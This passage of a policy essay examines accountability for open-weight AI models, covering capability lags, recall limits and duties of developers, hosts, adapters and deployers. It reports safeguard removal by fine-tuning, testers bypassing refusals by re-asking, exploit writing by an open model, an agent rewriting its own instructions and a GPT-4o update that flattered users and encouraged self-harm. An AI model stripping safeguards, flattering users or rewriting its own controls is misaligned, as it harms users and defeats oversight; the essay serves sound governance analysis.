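# Accountability for the Development, Release and Use of Open-Source AGI

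## What open-source AGI means and what accountability requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Open-source AGI would be such a system that anyone may download, run, study, change and share. Researchers and companies disagree about whether AGI exists yet, but powerful models that anyone can download already do. They raise the same problem of deciding who is accountable for what copies of a model do after its developer has published it. The candidates include the organisation that trained the model, whoever modified it, the platform that distributes it and the business that runs it, but each controls only part of the path from training to harm.

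### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives good outputs, and they store whatever the model has learned. According to the newsletter explainer *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and its file is several hundred gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file online, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer.

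Anyone who has the weights can also change them through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples to add a specialty or remove a behavior. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did; the same newsletter describes adapting a model in hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The largest models need much more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

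Open-source is a stricter condition than open-weight. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open-source software licences, published version 1.0 of its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition requires a developer to let everyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". A developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, but must describe where that data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

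The OSI's definition of open source requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. A developer whose licence forbids particular uses therefore cannot call its system open source in that sense.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "openness", which concerns the licence, from "completeness", which concerns how much of the work the developer releases. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, its final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, called Open Science, adds the training datasets and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. A release with a restrictive licence on any required component gets no class, however complete it is. White and colleagues wrote the framework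 partly to counter "openwashing", the practice of calling a model open source while withholding most of what the term implies.

By these standards, very little AI near the top of the field is open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. OSPO Alliance (2025) listed OLMo and Pythia as examples of fully open projects, but judged that Llama, Mixtral and Granite, which are all better known commercially, did not comply. In headlines, "open-source AI" nearly always means open-weight AI.

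### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, considers this the most economically minded definition in circulation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard. It divides this into ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, so by his definition high scores on familiar tasks count for little.

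These definitions measure different things, so they can give different answers about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and under the economic family it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

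Better models have not settled what counts as AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between requests. The test's makers cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* ranged from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models, to Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need.

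Tying a legal duty to the term "AGI" could undermine accountability in practice. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the definition can trigger regulation or delay it. A law that applied only "when a system is AGI" would give the system's developer a reason to argue about the definition, and on present evidence that argument could last for years. Duties tied to a system's measured abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, avoid that argument.

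It also means that researchers can study the problem without waiting for agreement. Astra is closed, so the strongest open-weight models are the closest thing to open AGI that anyone can observe. They show how publishing a model's weights affects control over it, because that effect is the same at any level of ability. They are less useful for estimating how much harm copies of a stronger model could do.

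### How capable the open models are

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Mozilla looked at the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Eight had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese-built.

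Analysts usually express the strength of such models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it on 3 December 2026, using an index designed for comparisons over time. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since.

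Cyber skills have had the closest official scrutiny because they bear directly on misuse. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones in these skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On a 32-step network attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal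 tests of models from 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks contain no active defenders.

There are newer figures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in October. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3 together and, by the account in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at attacking software. The estimates side by side, with two earlier ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

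| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their results are not enough to conclude that the cyber gap is widening. But AISI warned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the leap in cyber skill that two closed models had made in April. The autumn results are consistent with slower progress. The general figures may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public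 tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do damage. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

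### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a developer releases a model's weights, no one can recall the copies. According to Stanford HAI, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take two of its closed models offline in 2026. Anthropic could comply by cutting off access. The same order to an open-weight developer would stop downloads from the developer's own page, but existing copies would still work. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

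The developer also cannot see how people use private copies of the model, because those copies send nothing back. A closed developer can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts behind them. A business that runs an open model for customers can also monitor its own servers. Since the largest models need specialised hardware, such businesses probably handle a fair share of their use. But someone determined to avoid notice can run a smaller model at home.

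Finally, anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Filters that screen requests and replies run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting.

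A strong model is as hard to recall as a weak one, but mistakes in releasing it can do more harm. Because developers can do so little after publication, what they do beforehand matters more as models become more capable. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. As each new generation brings larger jumps in capability, a lag of a few months is less likely to give them enough time.

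### What openness adds to accountability

Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders look inside it, repeat one another's tests and publish what they find without anyone's consent. People who want to examine a closed model depend on its developer for access and see only what the developer's interface returns. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists independent evaluation of risks, biases and vulnerabilities among the main benefits of open weights, and part of AISI's safety research requires access to the weights.

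Openness also preserves evidence. AISI notes that a provider cannot alter or retire an open model once people are using it. This is valuable to investigators because an expert can test the exact version involved in an incident months later, provided somebody has identified it. The maker of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

How deeply outsiders can inspect a model depends on what the developer releases besides the weights. James Landay of Stanford HAI calls open weights without data or training code "open distribution". Outsiders can observe how such a model behaves, but they cannot trace a bias to the data that produced it or check the developer's account of how it built the model. To do that, they need something close to Class I of the Model Openness Framework, which Stanford HAI has adopted as its standard.

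A partly separate argument for open models concerns power. When a few firms hold all the capable models, they decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values built in, and customers who object have little leverage. An open model gives those customers an alternative, often a cheaper one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $46 with GLM-5.2. Open models also let people build what no large company would. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. But a few large laboratories train nearly all the leading open models too, and Landay warns of the "same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" only means downloadable.

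White and colleagues cite a systematic review that concluded that the benefits of open models outweigh the drawbacks. That review predates the cyber results of 2026, and a single verdict seems unlikely to hold for every model. Openness benefits accountability however capable the model is, but the potential harm from an irreversible release grows with the model's capability.

### Accountability as a relation

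In everyday speech, calling an official or a company "accountable" is often just praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from the narrower sense of accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold an actor to account. The second sense is more useful here because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

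*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, board or professional community. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability requires all of these elements. A developer that publishes a safety report and then ignores every question about it has been transparent, but nobody has held it to account. A regulator that can impose fines but cannot find out what happened is also unable to hold the developer to account.

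Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the test to AI itself and concludes that too often nobody can question it, let alone sanction it. For now, the actors worth pursuing over open models are the people and organisations that train, alter, distribute and run them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who suffer harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. That standard is demanding for open models, because the people harmed may have no contract with the developer and may not know which model was involved.

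Other writers have already broken Bovens's definition into parts that one can check separately. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, has five: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. Much the same division yields five questions to put to any arrangement for governing an open model, whether a statute, a licence or a company's promise:

- Who answers? There has to be an identifiable actor with a duty to explain itself.
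- To whom? Some forum must have the standing to demand the explanation.
- For what? The forum needs a standard, and it needs to know which conduct it is judging: the decision to publish, the testing beforehand, a later modification or a particular use.
- On what evidence? Questions achieve little if the forum cannot check the replies.
- With what consequence? Something must follow from an adverse judgement, be it a fine, an order, compensation or the loss of a position.

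Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes away its refusals and uploads the result under a false name, and someone else uses that version to break into a hospital's network. If the model had been closed, the developer might have logs of the attack and could close the attacker's account. Here it has no logs, and the hospital may never learn which model the intruder used. The person who removed the refusals is hard to find. A court could perhaps fine the developer, but no court order would get the model back. But if investigators recover the altered version, any competent expert can compare it with the original, work out how much effort the change took, and test whether the developer should have foreseen it, all without the developer's permission.

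## Assigning duties to everyone who controls a stage

Everyone involved in the attack on the hospital controlled something different, so a forum needs a different duty to judge each of them against.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) grew out of a workshop the nonprofit held with the code-sharing site GitHub. It lists fifteen measures for reducing harm from open models, such as filtering training data and moderating what a platform offers, and names one or more actors to lead each one. Developers lead on twelve and deployers, the businesses that run a model in a product for others, on six. Hosts, the platforms that store and distribute models, lead on five, and adapters, meaning anyone who modifies a published model, on only one. Partnership on AI expected adapters to need closer attention as their part of the chain matured,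 and later research supports this.

### What each actor controls and can know

The developer controls the training data, the tests, the documentation and the decision to publish. Before publication, it can also remove the safeguards itself and test what the model would do for a hostile user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of test as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open model, but also reports that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

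A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In one experiment that the *Singapore Consensus* cites, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes a filter that used less than 1% as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but it does not produce lasting refusals, and researchers do not know whether it can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

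After publication, the developer knows much less. Closed developers also lack information. Smith (2026), in *report on foundation model impacts released*, describes a study of 13 open and closed model providers that found the prevalence of harms and serious incidents was still unknown. But closed developers can still withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month.

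A host controls what its site lists, how easily people find it and who may upload. It can see accounts, descriptions and complaints, but not what happens to a file after someone downloads it. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement depends on logins, so a host has more power over people who upload models than over people who download them. A host that also runs models on its own servers can monitor their use, as a deployer can. The number of models limits what hosts can check. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, one of the main hosts, held over 900,000 models by early 2025. Hosts also have reason to resist reviewing every model before it goes up, because doing so would make them more like publishers than neutral platforms.

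An adapter controls the modification and knows its purpose. Many adapters do useful work that the developer lacks the time and expertise to do. Meditron, for example, is a medical version of Meta's Llama. But an adapter can also make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards or making it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied for improving finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

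Like any outsider, an adapter can learn only as much about the original model as the developer's release allows. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that weights, data, code and documentation each affect control and accountability differently. An adapter with the weights can test its version thoroughly, which is harder for someone who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's interface. But if the developer hasn't released the data, the adapter may not know which weaknesses its version has inherited.

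The deployer connects the model to data, tools and customers. It decides which filters to install and what to log, and it can see how people use the product, but it may know little about risks that arose at earlier stages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; suppliers may not realise they have created a risk; and some risks arise only when components from several suppliers interact, so nobody can see them until the product is in use.

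Users decide what an AI system is used for. Partnership on AI distinguishes intentional misuse from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. Better instructions may prevent reckless use, but they will not stop a fraudster. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expects businesses to check the AI systems they use for risks to others, though its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) is voluntary.

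| Actor | What it controls | What it can know | Duty it could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, tests, documentation, publication | What the model can do, with and without safeguards; little about later use | Test a tampered version, warn of known weaknesses, justify publication |
| Host | Listings, search results, uploaders' accounts, file checks | Descriptions, complaints, account details; little about downloaded copies | Show where a model came from, check files, act on complaints |
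| Adapter | The modification and its description | What it changed and why; often little about the original training | Retest the safeguards, document the change |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions, filters, logs, customer accounts | How customers use the product; often not the risks that arose earlier | Test the whole product, monitor it, cut off abusers, report incidents |
| User | The purpose of each use | Its own intentions and circumstances | Refrain from misuse; a business should also check that the system suits the task |

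An organisation that has several of these roles takes on the duties of each. It keeps those duties even if it gives the model away. The OECD counts distributing open-source software among the activities that call for due diligence.

### Why responsibility should follow control

The table is based on the assumption that duties belong with whoever controls a stage. Buytaert (2026) argues for this assumption in *Responsibility follows control*. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and favours open weights.

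Buytaert argues that people, not models, decide what data an AI system can reach, which tools it has and whether it may act without approval. A model may write a command that would delete a database, but the command runs only if somebody has given the system permission to run it. These choices determine whether harm is possible, so he concludes that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant ones, because they could still have changed the outcome. He points out that publishing a model's weights divides control among several organisations, whereas a closed developer would keep it in-house. Several actors can therefore be responsible for the same incident, each for its own missed chance to prevent it, and governments should spread their rules across these actors in the same way.

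The claim that people are responsible for what they control is a moral one, and it is plausible because it would be odd to blame someone for an event they had no power over. But power is not enough for blame if the person had no way of knowing about the danger. Buytaert concedes that control is not all that matters, which is why the table has a column for knowledge.

Drupal is his main example. If a site owner runs a fraudulent shop on Drupal, the owner, not the project, is responsible, but the project controls how it handles security flaws. When someone reports a flaw privately, Drupal's security team keeps the report confidential until a fix is ready, then publishes an advisory and tells owners to upgrade. The comparison works well for accidental flaws in AI models, but less well for misuse. Drupal's fixes protect people because site owners want to install them, whereas someone who has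 deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them.

Buytaert also compares AI to cars. The government sets safety standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and drivers have to pass a test. Bars need a licence to serve alcohol, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is the most instructive example because it is held responsible for what another person does after leaving, on the grounds that its staff could see the customer's condition. A deployer is in much the same position because its customers' requests pass through its servers. A developer that publishes weights has no such contact with users, so its responsibility needs some other basis.

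People can also use this principle as an excuse to look no further than their own stage. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers, which suggest that people in modular supply chains accept responsibility for the components they control but may ignore harm elsewhere. If every actor looks after only its own part, nobody examines how the parts work together.

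### Giving up control on purpose

A developer of an open model lacks control over copies of it because it chose to publish the model. Critics can fairly object that the developer should not escape responsibility by citing a loss of control that it caused, and that it should answer for any misuse it could have foreseen.

International standards for business tend to support the critics' position. The OECD updated its guidelines for multinational companies in 2023. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, companies should now consider harm by those who receive, license, buy or use their products, including through foreseeable misuse, and should take measures "prior to and at the point of sale". Their test is broader than control because it covers any company that caused a harm, contributed to it or is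 directly linked to it through a business relationship.

The developer controlled the decision to publish, so the principle already covers it. The developer has to answer for that decision in light of what it could have known at the time. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are in circulation, so a developer can hardly call such removal unforeseeable, and testing a model only with its refusals intact is not enough to justify publishing it. This does not make the developer responsible for everything people later do with the model. Almost any general-purpose tool will help somebody commit a crime, and a rule that made its maker responsible each time would end open publication, even of models that add little to what criminals can already do.

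*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to singling out open models, because researchers have removed safeguards from closed ones too by fine-tuning them. They did this to both the open Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service for the latter. This is a good reason to hold closed developers to a similar testing duty, but a weaker one for relaxing the duty on open developers, since OpenAI can suspend its fine-tuning service.

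The developer's share of responsibility would grow as models became more capable. If a single private use could cause a catastrophe, hosts and deployers might have no chance to intervene, and publication would be the last point at which anyone had control. Buytaert accepts this and would let governments block a release in such a case, under strict conditions. In July 2026, he wrote that he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous.

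### Many hands

Dividing responsibility among five actors also lets each of them blame the other four. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, and instead preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

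Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, in an essay on why accountability was eroding as societies came to depend on software. She identified four barriers to accountability, including the problem of many hands and the practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. AI developers do something similar when they attach disclaimers to their models.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how companies in AI supply chains blame one another. The firm that built a product says the fault lies in the model, the model's supplier blames the way the firm integrated it, and poor records make it hard to tell who is right. The result is a "nobody's fault" environment. Casper and colleagues expect open models to make this worse, because such models are more often modified and redistributed several times, frequently in different countries.

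Braham and van Hees show that the phrase can refer to two different situations. In a responsibility void, the combined actions of several people produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, at least some of those involved are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Fragmentation is inconvenient for a victim, who may have to pursue several parties, but it is better than a void because each of those parties still has something to answer for.

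Assigning duties in advance can turn many voids into fragmentation. If an adapter has a duty to retest safeguards and a deployer has a duty to test the finished product, someone is at fault when neither tests for a risk. This will not catch every risk that arises from interactions between components. The deployer seems best placed to look for those risks because it puts the components together, but it needs information from the other parties to do so. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* likewise keeps the main responsibility with the business that uses the system, while asking regulators to recognise those who shaped the risk earlier.

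*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) adds that, after a failure, an independent investigation should identify the structural defects as well as the individual mistakes, and particular people should then take charge of monitoring and fixing the structure. Its cases include the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007. The proposal suits organisations better than open models, where no one has authority over the whole chain. A regulator or a large host could perhaps do part of the job.

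### Actors nobody can reach

Even perfectly assigned duties achieve little if the party that breaks one is anonymous, is in a country that will not cooperate, or is a company that no longer exists. Adapters are the most likely to escape accountability, since one person using a false name can adapt a model.

When the adapter of a model cannot be found, one answer is to look to the host and the deployer, who can be. The host chooses to distribute an anonymous upload, and the deployer chooses to build a business on it. Either could have a duty to find out where the model came from, or to take more care when it cannot. This is compatible with the control principle as long as they answer for their own conduct, and are not made to pay for the adapter's wrongdoing merely because they can be found. Who should compensate the victims is a separate question for liability law.

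When a developer has dissolved, records matter most, because test results and documentation it lodged with a host or regulator will survive it. None of this helps when someone obtains the altered model privately and runs it at home, since there is no host or deployer to question. Only the user, if the police can find them, and the developer, for its original decision to publish, could then be held accountable.

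### An invented fraud

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model called Heron after testing it only with its refusals in place. An anonymous adapter fine-tunes Heron until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uploads the result as Heron-Free with a description that advertises the change. A host distributes Heron-Free and takes no action on two complaints. A firm downloads the model and sells access to it, promising customers that it has no filters. One customer uses the service to write messages in a bank's name, which trick several hundred people into transferring their savings.

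The customer committed the fraud, and nothing the others did excuses that. The firm was the last actor that could have stopped the fraud, and it has a great deal to explain because it chose a model without refusals, added no filters and processed every message on its own servers.

The host could not see the fraud, but it had the description and the complaints. It is not obvious that the host should have removed the model, since safety researchers have legitimate uses for unguarded models and Heron-Free was not built specifically for fraud. The host should at least have looked into the complaints and made the model's origin clear. The adapter knowingly removed the protection that might have stopped the customer, but cannot be found.

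The laboratory has to explain why it tested only the guarded version when it could expect somebody to remove the guards. If it had tested the unguarded version, it would probably have found that Heron writes false bank messages about as well as other models that are free to download, so publishing it might still have been reasonable. The laboratory decided carelessly, but its share of the blame for this fraud is small. Its share would be larger if the customer had done something that no other available model could have helped with.

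The adapter could also weaken Heron's refusals without meaning any harm, by fine-tuning it on ordinary customer-service conversations to make it more polite. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets degraded the safeguards of both open and closed models. In this case, the description would mention only politeness, the host would receive no complaints, and the firm would believe it was selling a polite assistant.

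The customer is as guilty as before, but the other parties' responsibility changes. The adapter was careless at most. Its duty was to run the same refusal tests before and after the change, which it could easily do only if the laboratory had published such tests. The laboratory's documentation therefore matters much more than in the deliberate case. The side effect has been public knowledge for years, and a laboratory that says nothing about it leaves adapters to discover it for themselves. The host bears almost no responsibility. The firm still should have tested what it sold, but it has a better excuse at the start, which lasts only until its logs show signs of fraud.

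If the laboratory warned adapters and the adapter ran the tests, but the tests missed the problem, there is almost no basis for holding anyone except the customer responsible.

### What remains unsettled

Experts disagree about which stage the law should regulate most heavily. Williams and colleagues compare regulating developers, regulating adapters, and keeping the current law but clarifying how its liability rules apply. They expect developers will need some obligation to limit the risks of later modification. They would regulate adapters directly only where adapters could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because adapters are so numerous and varied that direct rules would be hard to apply and could stifle innovation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it falls below the threshold in rules that cover only large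 modifications, such as the EU rules on when an adapter becomes a provider.

The evidence on harm is also thin. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of adapters causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that it may be hard to prove that a particular modification caused harm. The evidence on abuse images is now clearer, but it is still hard to say how much difference altered models make to fraud or hacking.

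AI agents, which take actions on their own to pursue a goal, challenge the first premise of the control principle. *No One to Blame* (2026) examines an open-source agent with a five-layer supply chain. It finds that it is unclear which organisation is accountable and that the chain cannot be reconstructed after an incident. The agent can also rewrite its own instruction file while running. Arguably, a person chose to allow this, but that person may have had little idea what the instructions would become.

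The International AI Safety Report 2026, a broad assessment of the evidence by outside experts, concludes that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. This seems too cautious about people who deliberately make such modifications. Someone who removes a model's refusals to help fraudsters is responsible, whether or not anyone can find them. The uncertainty is about how much the developer, the host and the deployer should have done in anticipation of such misuse.

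## Choosing who directs the project that builds the model

In the Heron example, the laboratory tested its model only with the refusals in place and then published it. To judge the people who made those decisions, a forum needs to know who they were, who could have overruled them and whether anyone outside the laboratory could see what they were doing. These questions are more pressing for an open model than for a closed one, because replacing the leaders after a bad release does not bring the weights back.

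Five kinds of body could direct an open AGI project. Their formal arrangements usually look like this:

| Body | Who appoints the decision-makers | Who can remove them | Who pays for computing power | Who can see the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Shareholders elect a board, which hires executives | The board, or whoever controls most of the votes | Investors and customers | Mainly directors and staff |
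| State or public laboratory | A ministry or public university | The same authority, and voters indirectly | Taxpayers | Varies with public-records law and the laboratory's own policy |
| Non-profit foundation | Its existing board or its paying members | The board or the members, seldom the users | Donors, members and grants | Often anyone, for technical decisions |
| Research consortium | The partner institutions | The partners, under their agreement | Research grants, often of time on a public supercomputer | Participants, sometimes the public |
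| Decentralised network | Founders at first, then members or holders of its tokens | The same voters, where the rules allow it | Token sales, or members who lend their machines | Anyone can see the votes, but not always the negotiations behind them |

Projects are often run more centrally than their formal rules suggest. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that build open language models for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. Even in several community projects, a small core group kept the final say over training.

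### Companies

Companies build most of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3. Meta's Llama is an older, well-documented example. Linåker and colleagues found that Meta worked on Llama with little outside collaboration before each release. Users can send requests, which Meta can take up or ignore. A Meta employee estimated that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and uploaded about 60,000 modified versions, but these users have no vote on the next model.

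Shareholders can vote, but their votes may have little effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that although anyone can buy shares in Meta and in Alphabet, Google's parent company, a few shareholders hold the controlling stakes. Ordinary investors can therefore question the leadership but cannot remove it.

A company at least makes it fairly clear who is accountable. It has directors, a legal address and usually some money, so a court or regulator knows where to start. But its internal accountability forum consists of people with a financial interest in the model and excludes people the model harms.

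### BigScience, a consortium of volunteers

BigScience, which ran from January 2021 to May 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to have a large community build a model together. It produced BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French public bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM was trained on that machine under a public grant of computing time. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and the organisers could trace contributions to the published results from 365 of them.

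The participants divided the work among working groups, eventually 30 of them, each with its own chairs. The stated rule was that groups decided by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead. Anyone could read the working documents by default. The participants drafted an ethical charter through meetings and written comments, then adopted the final version by questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues thought the questionnaire left less room for nuance but reached people who didn't have time to debate ethics.

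The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period and consensus took time, so groups that should have worked in sequence, such as those setting rules for data and those collecting it, had to work in parallel. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded otherwise. Linåker and colleagues report that between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on BigScience full-time, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief scientific officer had the final say. Both studies are open about how much the project depended on Hugging Face, although both have co-authors from the company.

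BigScience never became a legal entity, so people could join as individuals without lengthy approval from their employers, but the project could not pay anyone. This also makes accountability harder, because someone with a complaint about BLOOM today could approach Hugging Face or individual contributors, but there is no BigScience organisation with a duty to respond.

Only 24 participants answered a survey at the end of BigScience, and most of their suggestions were for more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier. BigCode, the follow-up project, has a steering committee led by one employee from Hugging Face and one from the software company ServiceNow. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the committee breaks ties as a last resort when the community cannot agree. BigCode is easier to hold to account than BigScience because its rules specify who makes the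 final decision, though it may be no more democratic.

### Apertus, a public model

Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which joins the country's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and its national supercomputing centre, CSCS. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the decision to build Apertus to the launch of Alps, a supercomputer with about 11,000 specialised processors. The initiative also wanted Switzerland to keep control over the AI it uses, and to show that a developer could respect data owners' rights.

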